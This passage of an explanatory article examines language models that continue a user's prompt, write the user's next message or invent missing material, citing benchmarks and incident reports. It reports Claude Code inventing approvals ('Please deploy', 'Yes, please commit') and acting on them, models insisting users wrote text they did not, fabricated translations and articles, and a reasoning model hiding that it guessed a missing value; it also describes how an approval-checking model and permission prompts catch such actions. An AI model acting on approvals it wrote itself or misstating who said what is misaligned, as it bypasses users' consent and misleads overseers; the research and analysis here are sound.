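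The LessWrong thread suggests that post-training played a part. A participant who used OpenRouter, which bypasses the app and its memories, also got messages from invented users with manic beliefs, and found variations on them quite common. It is hard to say how common, because nobody in the thread counted the topics in a complete set of replies. Another participant suspected that people share the alarming replies but not the cooking recipes. A third had seen almost only safety-related material, but had nearly always asked for a "transcript", which may have prompted it.

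Most users were probably just confused for a few minutes. The harm could be much greater for someone who is losing touch with reality and has told Claude about it. If the app saved those conversations as memories, a failed paste could return a message that seems to confirm the delusion and mentions people the user knows. Nicholls, who found some of the replies uncomfortable despite knowing what they were, thought they could harm an unwary user.

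### Why the model said the user had written it

Whenever Nicholls asked a follow-up question, Opus 5 insisted that Nicholls had written the strange text. The person who started the LessWrong thread consistently got the same answer.

A model's only record of what it wrote is normally the conversation. Here the text after the assistant marker read exactly like something a user would paste below "see the below", and the model evidently gave more weight to the content than to the marker. The same thing happened within a single reply when Opus 5 invented the message about mooncakes and answered it.

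The thread's first post treats the model's answer as a sign that it had been continuing the user's prompt. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Opus 5 would probably give the same answer about any user-like text under the assistant's marker, including a message leaked from somebody else's conversation.

### Leaked conversations or invented ones?

Some users did believe they were reading other people's messages. The suspicion was reasonable at the time. On July 27, the day the fault began to circulate, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude conversations had turned up in Google's search results. Their owners had used the share button, which puts a snapshot of a chat at its own web address, so the incident is no evidence that private chats could appear in someone else's replies. But it gave people a reason to worry about privacy just as Opus 5 began producing what looked like strangers'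 requests. A few replies even resembled internal letters at Anthropic, addressed to "Dario and Amanda". (Dario Amodei is the company's chief executive.)

Nicholls considers a leak "vanishingly unlikely", partly because many replies contained details from their own life. No other user would have written about Luke, Tom and their joint paper, so those replies could not have leaked from strangers. This doesn't explain where the duck story came from.

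The supposed users' writing style is evidence about replies like the duck story. Nicholls noticed that they favoured words such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely", which Claude overuses, and the LessWrong post reports the same habit along with many long dashes. Real users don't all write like Claude. However, one participant thought the text felt much more human than Claude's usual prose, and another had seen both kinds. People also pick up phrases from chatbots or paste in text that a chatbot wrote, so one such word doesn't prove that Claude wrote a message.

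Better evidence comes from users who received the kind of text their prompt had announced. Someone who typed "see the math proof below" received a proof. A model continuing the prompt would produce such a match, but a fault that mixed up two customers' conversations would do so only by chance. The blogger's API tests also suggest that the model was continuing the prompt. They returned several stories called "The Cartographer's Confession", no two of them identical, and Nicholls got "The Cartographer's Daughter" in the app. A leak of one stored story would be more likely to repeat it word for word.

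Claude has produced text of this kind before without exposing anyone's conversations. In a separate incident in 2026, described on the blog noperator.dev, the blogger asked Claude's research feature about the causes of the First World War. In 5 to 10 per cent of attempts, the task's title had stray text attached, usually fragments of code but sometimes an unrelated request, such as one about Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney. The blogger feared that these were other users' prompts and reported them. Anthropic replied that they were examples its staff had written for the system prompt, and that the page was displaying them by mistake.

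That case also shows that a leak doesn't have to involve another customer. Opus 5 might have copied text from its instructions or repeated a message it had memorised in training. Neither would explain the replies about Luke and Tom, but an occasional copied sentence among thousands of invented ones would be very hard to detect from outside. Continuation accounts for nearly everything users reported, and nobody has traced any of the replies to a real person's chat.

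### Why the app's system prompt did not prevent it

0dev's *Claude Opus 5 System Prompt Leaked on GitHub, Revealing 34,000-Token Instruction Set* describes a system prompt as long as roughly 25,000 English words. The site is unsigned and the figure is unconfirmed, but the leaked text covers memory across sessions, which suggests that it belongs to the app. On August 9, Willison quoted a passage from the Opus 5 system prompt that tells Claude how to answer questions about a dispute over export controls. Anthropic was evidently willing to add instructions for very specific situations.

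One possible explanation is that "see the below" is a much stronger trigger than hyphens alone. With the messaging prompt in the API, the odds of a document after three hyphens were at most about 1 to 7.5. A LessWrong participant using the app saw the fault about 70 per cent of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose the app's system prompt is just as good as the messaging prompt at making the model expect a chat. The added words would then have to multiply the odds by at least

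(7 / 3) / (1 / 7.5) = 17.5

That is a large factor, but a plausible one for a phrase whose purpose is to announce more text. The 70 per cent is one person's rough estimate, so the result is only a rough guide.

The app's prompt may also be worse than the short one at showing the model that it is in a chat. At 25,000 words, with headings and sections, it looks much like a document, and only a tiny part of it describes a user in a messaging app. Saved memories add more text that isn't conversation. A developer could test this by sending "see the below" and three hyphens through the API with the short prompt, with the long one, and with both. No one seems to have made this comparison.

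The LessWrong participant who triggered the fault almost every time through OpenRouter was using OpenRouter's default system prompt. So a model may still continue a user's text whether it has a service's default prompt or a very long set of instructions.

### Who could reproduce it

Reports conflicted so much that some people doubted their own typing. The table lists the clearest reports from the LessWrong thread, with Nicholls's experience for comparison. The app does not save incognito chats to the user's history.

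| Access | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app, paid Max plan | low thinking, with a "Quick answer" button that skips it; probably a real dash | normal reply |
| Claude app, apparently the same person | low or medium thinking, no "Quick answer"; corrected characters | fault about 70 per cent of the time |
| Claude app | memory off, and also incognito; more than 30 tries | no fault |
| Anthropic's developer platform, same person as the row above | low thinking | fault |
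| Claude app, different accounts on the same plan | incognito | fault on some accounts only |
| OpenRouter | thinking off, default system prompt | fault almost every time |
| Claude app, Nicholls | memory on | fault, until early August |

Bad luck can't explain the 30 failures. If the fault had occurred 70 per cent of the time for that person too, the chance of missing it 30 times in a row would be 0.3^30, or about 2 in 10 million billion. The wrong characters are a more plausible explanation, but the same person triggered the fault on the developer platform, presumably by pasting the same prompt.

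Whether memory is on doesn't determine whether the fault occurs either. Nicholls reports that many users could trigger it in temporary chats but not with memory on, while Nicholls triggered it with memory on and could not work out why. The person who failed 30 times to trigger it had memory off. Saved memories may change how often the fault occurs, and they certainly change what the model writes.

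It is unclear whether thinking helps. The Max subscriber stopped using "Quick answer" and corrected the characters at the same time, so either change could explain the improvement. Low and medium thinking did not prevent the fault in the app. Nobody in the thread reports trying the highest setting, which seemed to help in the blogger's four calls on Bedrock.

That leaves differences between accounts. The participant who compared several accounts on the same plan concluded that some could not produce the fault, probably because Anthropic's servers handled them differently. This is plausible because software companies often give a new version to some customers before others. Timing could produce the same pattern. Another participant wrote that the prompt had worked in the app with their personal instructions switched on, but that Anthropic had since patched it. If a fix reached accounts gradually,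 people testing on the same day would have got different results, and the API could have stayed vulnerable after the app was safe. The reports include too few dates and settings to show which explanation is right, and both may be true.

### The apparent patch

Six days after the first posts on X, Nicholls could no longer reproduce the fault reliably on Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 still produced it more readily. Anthropic does not seem to have announced a fix since, though a line in the app's release notes would be easy to miss.

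The difference between the two models is a small clue about what changed. A filter that caught unfinished messages before they reached any model would presumably have protected Opus 4.8 too, so Anthropic may have changed something specific to Opus 5, such as its system prompt, its thinking settings or the model itself. Anthropic publishes the app's system prompts, so anyone with the versions from before and after August 2 could check whether it added an instruction about messages that promise text but don't include it.

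## Models that write the user's next message

A chat model can also answer a complete message properly and then write the user's next one. Opus 5 did something similar in two of the runs without a system prompt. But nobody had asked it for anything in those runs, and it could only produce text, whereas a coding agent can act on a user message it has made up.

In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes two cases from January 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which lets Claude read files and run commands on the user's computer. In one case, Dwyer asked it to preview an unpublished article and name the five worst typos or errors. Claude found five real ones, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was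 your message!" It then corrected the errors and published the article again.

In the other case, Claude had found only some of the flights Dwyer wanted. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, answered as Dwyer, "That's enough, thanks!", and stopped. In the same answer, it praised a fare from Amsterdam to Johannesburg and promised to look up the Paris route by hand.

Neither mistake did lasting harm. A second article, Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), describes a more alarming case from Reddit, in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" and then attributed the order to the user. An H100 is an expensive Nvidia processor that people often rent for AI work, and tearing one down usually means deleting the rented machine and anything stored on it.

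*Edward James Young's Shortform*, on LessWrong, reported in April 2026 that Claude Code wrote user messages while monitoring training runs by itself. Between checks it would write a message beginning "Human:", which sometimes told it to monitor the runs differently, and it made the change. Young had seen this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A commenter in the same thread reported that Claude had just asked whether to commit its work (save it to the project's history) when a notice arrived that a background experiment had finished. Claude then wrote "Yes, please commit" and added an instruction to change a default setting. The commenter interrupted to say they hadn't typed that. This time Claude agreed, and said it hadn't changed anything.

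Most of these invented messages give the model permission to do something. One participant in Young's thread worried that models could come to rely on this, because a model that invents a user's permission to skip a test can skip it and still be following instructions. A simpler explanation is that users usually answer yes to questions like "Shall I commit this?", so a text predictor that goes on to write the user's reply will usually write a yes. Dwyer also points out that users are less likely to notice an invented message that changes nothing.

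### Gemini's invented users

Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental did the same thing about a year earlier. *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum that probably opened in early 2025, describes a user who asked the model questions about a document without supplying it. The model worked out the answers anyway and got them all right. It then wrote the user's next message, including a promise to provide the text, and made up the text too.

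The same user later posted two model replies to Spanish exercises on the past tense of *ser* and *ir*. In one, the model numbered its six answers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and wrote "blank" beside each number in between. The reply ended, "Excellent! All forms and infinitives are correct", which the user took as another case of the model inventing the user's words.

Another participant told the model to write only its own responses and not to simulate the user's prompts. This was "somewhat able to control" the problem. It is weak evidence that the instruction works, because the participant gave no counts and had also lowered the limit on reply length. A lower limit could hide the fault by itself, since an invented user message comes at the end of a reply and is cut off first. The participant also found the model much better the next day and suspected that Google had been working on it.

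### Wrong label or wrong speaker?

Dwyer blamed the software around the model. On this view, Claude Code takes text that Claude wrote for itself, such as its reasoning, and sends it back with a user's role marker. Claude would then have good reason to insist that the user wrote it.

The rival view is that the software gets the labels right and the model loses track of who is speaking. Claude's insistence doesn't count against this, because Opus 5 was just as sure that Nicholls had written the strange replies to "see the below". Gemini wrote user messages through different software, and readers of Dwyer's article mentioned similar trouble on ChatGPT's website. A model's reasoning also usually discusses what the user wants, whereas the invented messages, such as "Please deploy", sound like something a user would type. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026)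 found that models judge who is speaking more by how text sounds than by its role marker.

Dwyer acknowledged these doubts in an update to the second article, and also mentioned a suspicion that the fault appears when a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. That would fit long sessions like Young's monitoring loops, but none of these reports includes the length of the conversations.

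Some of the disagreement goes away if we separate writing a message from labelling it. A model almost certainly wrote "Those are all intentional actually", because ordinary software is very unlikely to have composed it. It is still unclear which role marker the words had when Claude next read them.

Both steps can go wrong at once. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a May 2026 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user's agent running Opus 4.7 offered options A, B and C. A message in Chinese choosing B then appeared, although the user had sent nothing. The message included a date and the tags that Cursor puts around a user's query, and the agent acted on it.

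Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The software sometimes sent the model a notice that its last reply had been interrupted and that it should continue, even when the reply was finished. The model also copied labels and tags from its prompt into its replies, where they looked like real user messages. Together, these bugs kept the agent running and used up part of the user's quota. Cursor later reported that newer versions had mostly fixed the false notices, but that it was still working on the copied labels. The user received about $30 in compensation but stopped using Cursor.

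### What the logs could settle

Claude Code keeps a log of every session. *claude code transcript format*, an online description of these logs, lists separate entries for user and assistant messages, and each assistant entry names the model that wrote it. The *Claude Code Glossary* from Apache SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring project, also describes a field that records whether a message came from a human or a background task. It lists "synthetic" as the model name for assistant entries that the software wrote without a model.

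An agent sends the conversation back to the model at each step, and the software could change a label while building the request. An investigator would therefore need both the log entry containing "Please deploy" and the request that Claude Code sent next.

| Log entry with "Please deploy" | Next request to the model | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| assistant, with a real model name | assistant's marker | the model wrote the line and then misjudged the speaker |
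| assistant, with a real model name | user's marker | the software mislabelled the line, as Dwyer suspected |
| assistant, with the name "synthetic" | either marker | the software inserted the line |
| user, with a human origin | user's marker | the software recorded the line wrongly, or somebody typed it |

The published accounts of Dwyer's cases don't include this evidence. In the excerpt in Young's thread, Claude Code displayed "Yes, please commit" with the same bullet as Claude's replies and put a different symbol beside the commenter's own words. Claude Code therefore showed the line as Claude's, but the request to the model could still have labelled it differently.

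The background notice in that excerpt suggests a third explanation, which does not depend on mislabelled reasoning. Claude Code puts a lot of text in the user's slot that no user typed. sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) counted 17,305 events with the user role in 88 threads and found that 86.7 per cent were not plausibly human input. Many of these were command output or text that Claude Code had inserted by design.

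Suppose Claude asks "Shall I commit this?" and a notice about a finished experiment arrives where the user's reply would go. The software then calls the model again, though the user hasn't answered. Claude can ignore the notice, repeat its question, wait, or write the answer that seems to be missing. Missing command output may also lead a model to invent text. According to yurukusa (2026), an independent guide to Claude Code's faults, when one of several simultaneous commands fails, the others can come back empty, and Opus 4.8 sometimes makes up their results. In one bug report, it also made up a user instruction.

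Anthropic does not seem to have explained Dwyer's incidents. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes, none of which involved invented or mislabelled user messages. One was a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It might have made Claude more easily confused, but it ran only from March 26 to April 10. Dwyer's examples are from January, before the bug began, and Young saw the fault in Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, after the bug had ended.

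The closest thing to a statement on this is one line in Claude Code's release notes from July 2026. Anthropic reworded the notices from background tasks to make clear that the user hasn't replied, with the aim of "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". Anthropic evidently knew that Claude could act on made-up approvals and saw these notices as one point where this could happen. The new wording is still only text for the model to read, and the release notes give no figures on how well it works. But the model reads it just when it might answer for the user, so the wording could work better than a general warning at the start of a long session.

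### What a stop sequence can catch

A stop sequence, which worked for the helper bot on OpenAI's forum, doesn't depend on the model understanding anything. The developer sends one or more strings with the prompt, such as a new line followed by "Human:", and the software checks for them as the model writes:

1. The model picks a token, and the software adds it to the reply.
2. The software checks whether the reply now contains one of the strings. It has to compare text, because a string like "Human:" may take several tokens.
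3. If there is no match, the model picks another token. If there is one, generation halts.

A special token that marks the start of a user's turn can serve as a stop in the same way.

The messages in Young's monitoring loops began with "Human:", so a stop sequence matching that label would have ended the reply before Claude could write and follow the instruction. The same stop sequence would not have worked in Dwyer's typo case, because the user message Claude wrote had no label. After listing the errors, Claude would still have started a new paragraph with "Those are all intentional actually", continued to "Please deploy", and then issued the command that publishes the article.

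| Invented message | How it begins | Result of a stop at "Human:" |
|---|---|---|
| Dwyer, typos | "Those are all intentional" | missed |
| Dwyer, flights | "That's enough, thanks!" | missed |
| Young, monitoring loop | "Human:" | caught |
| Commenter in Young's thread | "Yes, please commit" | missed |
| Gemini, Spanish exercise | "Excellent!" | missed |
| Cursor, choice of option B | "Human:" and a date | caught, if the model wrote it |
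| Cursor, false interruption | "Your previous response was interrupted" | missed, because the software wrote it |

Adding "Please deploy" to the list wouldn't help much, since the next invented user might write "ship it". Adding just "please" would cut off many ordinary replies. Even a person can't always tell where an unmarked user turn begins. Gemini's "Excellent!", for example, might have been an invented user praising the model or the model praising itself.

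Stopping generation at "Human:" can also cut off text the user asked for. If a developer asks Claude to write a sample conversation for testing a chatbot, the reply may end at the first line of dialogue.

A written instruction such as the one in the Gemini thread can cover both marked and unmarked turns, because it describes what the model should avoid rather than relying on exact characters. But it only makes an invented turn less likely, and nobody seems to have measured by how much. It may also affect the model's other work. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited how much Claude wrote between commands and in its final replies. Later tests showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. A developer who adds "never write the user's turn" should test the model on ordinary tasks as well as check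 for invented messages.

### Approval that the model can't write

Requiring confirmation can stop a model from acting on a user message it invented. In early 2026 Claude Code still asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Dwyer had been running Claude with these prompts switched off since about June 2025. With them on, Claude could still have written "Please deploy", but Dwyer would normally have had a chance to refuse the command.

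The approval has to come from outside the conversation. If Claude asks "Shall I commit this?", the answer is more text, which Claude can write itself. When a user presses a key at a permission prompt, the answer goes to the software.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

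Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automatic check by another model, which blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review to the check would have gained very little. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than people whose own work was at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. The experiment used planted dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either method would catch an ordinary command that follows an invented request.

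The dispute over labels matters because the automatic check reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed commands, but not Claude's own text, which Anthropic removes so that Claude can't talk the check into approving something. If "Please deploy" is in Claude's text, the check reads only the user's request for a list of typos and Claude's command to publish the article. If the software has labelled the line as the user's, the check treats it as permission to publish.

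The check can also misjudge how far a user's real permission extends. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action.

Neither kind of approval would have helped with Dwyer's flights, because Claude ran no command after "That's enough, thanks!" and there was nothing to approve. Dwyer had to notice that the search had stopped too soon.

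## Requests that depend on missing material

A message like "Summarise the report below" reads as complete even when the user forgot to attach the report. A model that can make up a user's next message can also make up the missing report.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, includes a blatant failure. A user asked for a translation of an Italian audio file but supplied no file. OLMo 7B, a small open model that can't process audio, replied "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" and then made up a speech about national security and border protection, which it presented as the translation.

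Opus 5's replies to "see the below" often read as if the user had written them. OLMo's reply reads like ordinary help from an assistant, which makes it harder to notice that the model is guessing at the missing material. Someone whose report failed to upload may receive a fluent summary and assume it describes that report.

### Articles nobody supplied

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for a reply that ignores part of a request or responds to a part the model invented. Its benchmark, FaithQA, has 20,068 queries, about 15,000 of which lack something the task needs.

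The researchers collected 200 news articles and wrote prompts that each required three pieces of text. One task was to judge how well a response answered a query, using an article as the reference. Another was to explain how three articles were related, and the third was to summarise and compare three articles. They then removed one piece of text from each prompt. A good reply would ask for the missing piece or decline to continue.

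They tested seven models from 2024 on a sample of the queries. None was a reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers). The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4o graded as having no faults.

| Model | Judging a response | Relating three articles | Summarising three articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 15 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 22 | 11 |
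| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The low scores are more believable than the ranking. For judging a response, Hao and colleagues report overall scores of 23 per cent for Mistral and 9 per cent for GPT-4o, but their breakdown of the same results by topic and by missing piece averages about 2 per cent for Mistral and 25 per cent for GPT-4o. They also compared the grader's scores with people's only on queries that had nothing missing.

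The breakdown suggests that models notice a missing response more easily than a missing reference article. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a faultless reply in about 48 per cent of cases when the response it had to judge was missing, but in only 10 per cent when the article was missing. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet showed the same pattern. This makes sense, because a model that has the response can still write a plausible judgement of it without the article.

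When the task involved three articles and one was absent, most of the faulty replies made up the third (79 to 95 per cent for every model except Mistral). Sometimes a model invented the article without saying so. In one example, GPT-4o summarised all three articles, including the one it had never received, and explained how the third supported the first. At other times a model said the article was hypothetical but used it anyway. Users who see this label can at least tell that something didn't arrive, but it is easily lost if they copy only the conclusion. Hao and colleagues don't report how often each kind of reply occurred.

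GPT-4o also worked around some missing material by changing the task. When the query was missing, it judged how well the response summarised the article instead of how well it answered the query. Every sentence in such a reply could be true, so fact-checking could miss the problem.

### A sprint of unknown length

A missing number is easier to analyse than a missing article, because arithmetic shows exactly what the gap leaves open. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a definition. Let P be the facts in a problem, Q the question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers that follow from them. Removing one fact leaves P′. The problem now has a missing premise if

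|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

In other words, there was exactly one answer before the deletion, and now there are none or several.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. If we delete the sprint length and call it d, we can only work out that he runs 9d metres a week, which is different for every value of d.

A model that guesses might reply, "A sprint is usually 100 metres, so James runs 900 metres a week." The multiplication is correct, but the total is 360 metres too high. A model that had seen the original problem in training might fill in 60 and get the expected answer, which would hide that it had supplied the missing distance itself.

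A better reply would be, "James runs nine sprints a week, but I don't have the length of a sprint. How long is each one? If it is d metres, the total is 9d metres." The user learns which number is missing and still gets the part of the answer that doesn't depend on it.

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their mathematics questions by deleting everything before the final question. One of these asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground, and offers four answers. If the ladder is L metres long and its foot is moving away from the wall at v metres per second, the speed is

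(v / 3) × √(L² − 9)

The question gives neither L nor v. If the ladder is 3√2 metres long, the top moves as fast as the foot, so any of the four answers could be correct, depending on v.

They gave this question to s1.1, a reasoning model built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Early in its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that the ladder's length was missing and that the user might have forgotten to include it. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the answer choices, and chose 6√2. Its final reply did not mention that the length was missing.

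### How reasoning models spend their tokens

Fan and colleagues took 582 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset and removed one number from each. They compared models' replies to the altered and original problems, and used GPT-4o to judge whether a reply had pointed out that a number was missing.

| Model | Mean tokens, complete problem | Mean tokens, number deleted | Replies that identified the gap |
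|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| s1.1 | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The last four are reasoning models. On the incomplete problems, s1.1 wrote 23 times as much as Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was built from, and identified the gap about a third as often. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek R1 spent several minutes and thousands of tokens before it answered 2.

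OpenAI's o1 is an exception. It had the best result in the table and wrote less than the other reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model worse at handling these requests.

AbstentionBench covers much more than mathematics. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright because context is missing or the answer is unknown, out of date or a matter of opinion. Its main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A reply counts as abstaining if it asks for clarification, expresses uncertainty or covers several interpretations.

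Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning training reduced recall by 24 per cent on average, though their scores show that this means percentage points. Average recall was 71 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B but 43 per cent for s1.1, its reasoning-trained counterpart. It was 66 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B but 46 per cent for a version trained on DeepSeek R1's output. Both reasoning models were slightly more accurate on questions that had answers. Size made little difference to recall, which was 66 per cent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 68 per cent with 405 billion.

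Models seem to find a small gap harder to notice than a large one. o1 held back from answering about 95 per cent of the time when everything before the final question was deleted from GSM8K problems, but it identified the gap in only 56 per cent of Fan and colleagues' problems, which were missing one number. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't exactly comparable. Answer options may also make models more likely to guess. Some models almost always answered multiple-choice medical questions even after researchers had removed the patient's details.

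### Why training can reward a guess

Suppose training gives a model one point for a correct final answer and nothing for any other reply. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while a clarifying question earns none. Guessing therefore always scores higher on average than asking, even when the model is choosing blindly among four options.

Taking away c points for a wrong answer would change this. A guess would then earn

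p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is negative when p is below c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer cost one point, the model would do better to ask whenever its chance of being right was under half.

Kirichenko and colleagues began to suspect rewards of the first kind after studying Tülu 3, an open model family with a published version from each stage of post-training. Recall fell after the stage that rewarded checkable answers, but only by one or two percentage points on average. On questions with missing context, the smaller model's recall dropped sharply at an earlier stage, when it learned from example conversations. The researchers think those examples contained too few incomplete requests, so the model may have learned to answer whether or not a request was complete.

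The habit also spreads easily. After Fan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of R1's replies to unsolvable formulas, it wrote longer replies to word problems and identified fewer gaps in them. They blame training that does too little to limit the length of reasoning. The result stated in the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports that explanation.

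Another approach, in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), is to train a model to return a fixed "I don't know". Software can recognise that answer easily, but a user who forgot an attachment would learn more from "I can't see the report".

### Noticing the gap and acting on it

The ladder problem shows that a model can write down exactly what is missing and still guess. Recognizing that a request is incomplete and changing the reply accordingly are separate skills, and training can reward or neglect either one. Researchers now study the gap between these skills as a problem of its own, as in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026).

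Fan and colleagues measured both skills on their word problems. In 95.5 per cent of cases, R1's reasoning included doubt that the problem was solvable, usually by about the second step, but only 16.5 per cent of its replies identified the missing information. For s1.1, the figures were 100 and 16 per cent.

These figures probably exaggerate how well the models detect gaps. A model that questions every problem would score 100 per cent, and Fan and colleagues don't report how often the models doubted complete problems. Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting doubts in the reasoning produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and check itself. Still, the models did react to the deletion. R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per incomplete problem and four times per complete one.

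Better evidence comes from models' internal activity. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but their replies often omit this. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used a similar signal, read by a probe (a simple classifier of a model's internal activity) in open models from four families. When the probe indicated that a user's turn lacked information, software made the model ask a clarifying question. The probe identified such turns far more precisely than chance, and the conversations succeeded nearly as often as with a probe that was always right.

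The researchers didn't have to retrain the models, which suggests that much of the necessary information was already in them. But the method needs access to a model's internal activity. A developer who uses Claude or GPT through an API doesn't have that access and can change only the text sent to the model, including the system prompt.

### Llama 2's leaning towards yes

An older result seems to show that post-training damages detection itself. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?*, took requests that a model could carry out with software tools and removed details the tools needed. In one request, the user wanted to validate a VAT number but didn't give it. The researchers then asked each model whether it could proceed, yes or no.

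They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of incomplete requests that a model catches with the share of its "no" answers that are correct. With 13 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 2 scored 62 out of 100 as a base model and 6 as a chat model. The 70-billion-parameter versions scored 46 and 17. (The smallest versions both scored close to zero.)

However, the base models' accuracy was barely above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Let r be the share of incomplete requests to which a model answers "no", and f the share of complete ones. With equal numbers of each,

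accuracy = (1 + r − f) / 2

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

Solving these for the 13-billion-parameter base model gives r ≈ 77 per cent and f ≈ 71 per cent. It output "no" for about three-quarters of all requests, whether or not anything was missing. The chat model output "no" for about 3 per cent of incomplete requests and under 1 per cent of complete ones. Neither model's answers depended much on whether anything was missing, so post-training mainly replaced a bias towards "no" with a much stronger bias towards "yes".

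Newer models did much better. On the same kind of test, GPT-4o caught about 92 per cent of incomplete requests and wrongly rejected 16 per cent of complete ones. Nine people who tried a sample caught 82 per cent and wrongly rejected 20 per cent, which suggests that it was debatable whether some of the requests were complete.

Models can also fail to notice that a user has left out details when a tool call succeeds without them. The researchers showed models successful calls that used made-up details and asked whether the user had supplied enough information. GPT-4o was right in 79 per cent of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 7 per cent. When the call had returned an error, all three were right at least 96 per cent of the time.

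### What a system prompt can change

Kirichenko and colleagues tried a system prompt that told models to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified and not to assume what the user meant. It also told them to answer "I don't know" when there was too little evidence. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little change in the share of refusals that were justified. The researchers show the gain only in charts and give no figure for it, and they doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness. (Anthropic gives Claude a narrower instruction, about files that may not really be attached.)

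Telling a model to ask for missing material isn't always enough. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry in a competition for chat systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. When the search returned no documents, Claude 4.5 Haiku replied that it didn't know in 79 per cent of 97 cases. Qwen2.5-32B, which had the best average recall in AbstentionBench, did so in only 24 per cent and often made up an answer.

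Questions that were too vague or had several meanings were harder. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.34 on them and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.32, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 on answerable questions. The benchmark's creators had already seen models pick one interpretation and answer that, even when the prompt told them to ask for more information. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

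A procedure may work better than a general request. Yang and colleagues wrote a system prompt that told the model to check, in order, what the user wants, what information that requires, which tool fits, and whether the user has supplied everything the tool needs. The table shows the prompt's effect on requests with missing details for ToolBench, a set of real-world tools. The percentages come from solving the same two equations.

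| Model | Prompt | Incomplete requests caught | Complete requests wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | plain | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | with checks | 91% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | plain | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | with checks | 93% | 38% |

The checks mostly made GPT-4o more likely to answer "no". The gap between the two rates grew only from 49 to 54 percentage points. For GPT-4o-mini it grew from 15 to 52, so the weaker model also became better at telling complete requests from incomplete ones. A system prompt can therefore improve detection if it makes a model check for something it would otherwise skip, but it more reliably changes how the model responds when it is unsure whether a request is complete.

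Hao and colleagues put a similar check in their grader's prompt, telling it to ask for any article the user had forgotten to include. They don't report trying this instruction on the models that had invented the articles, though that would have been an obvious experiment.

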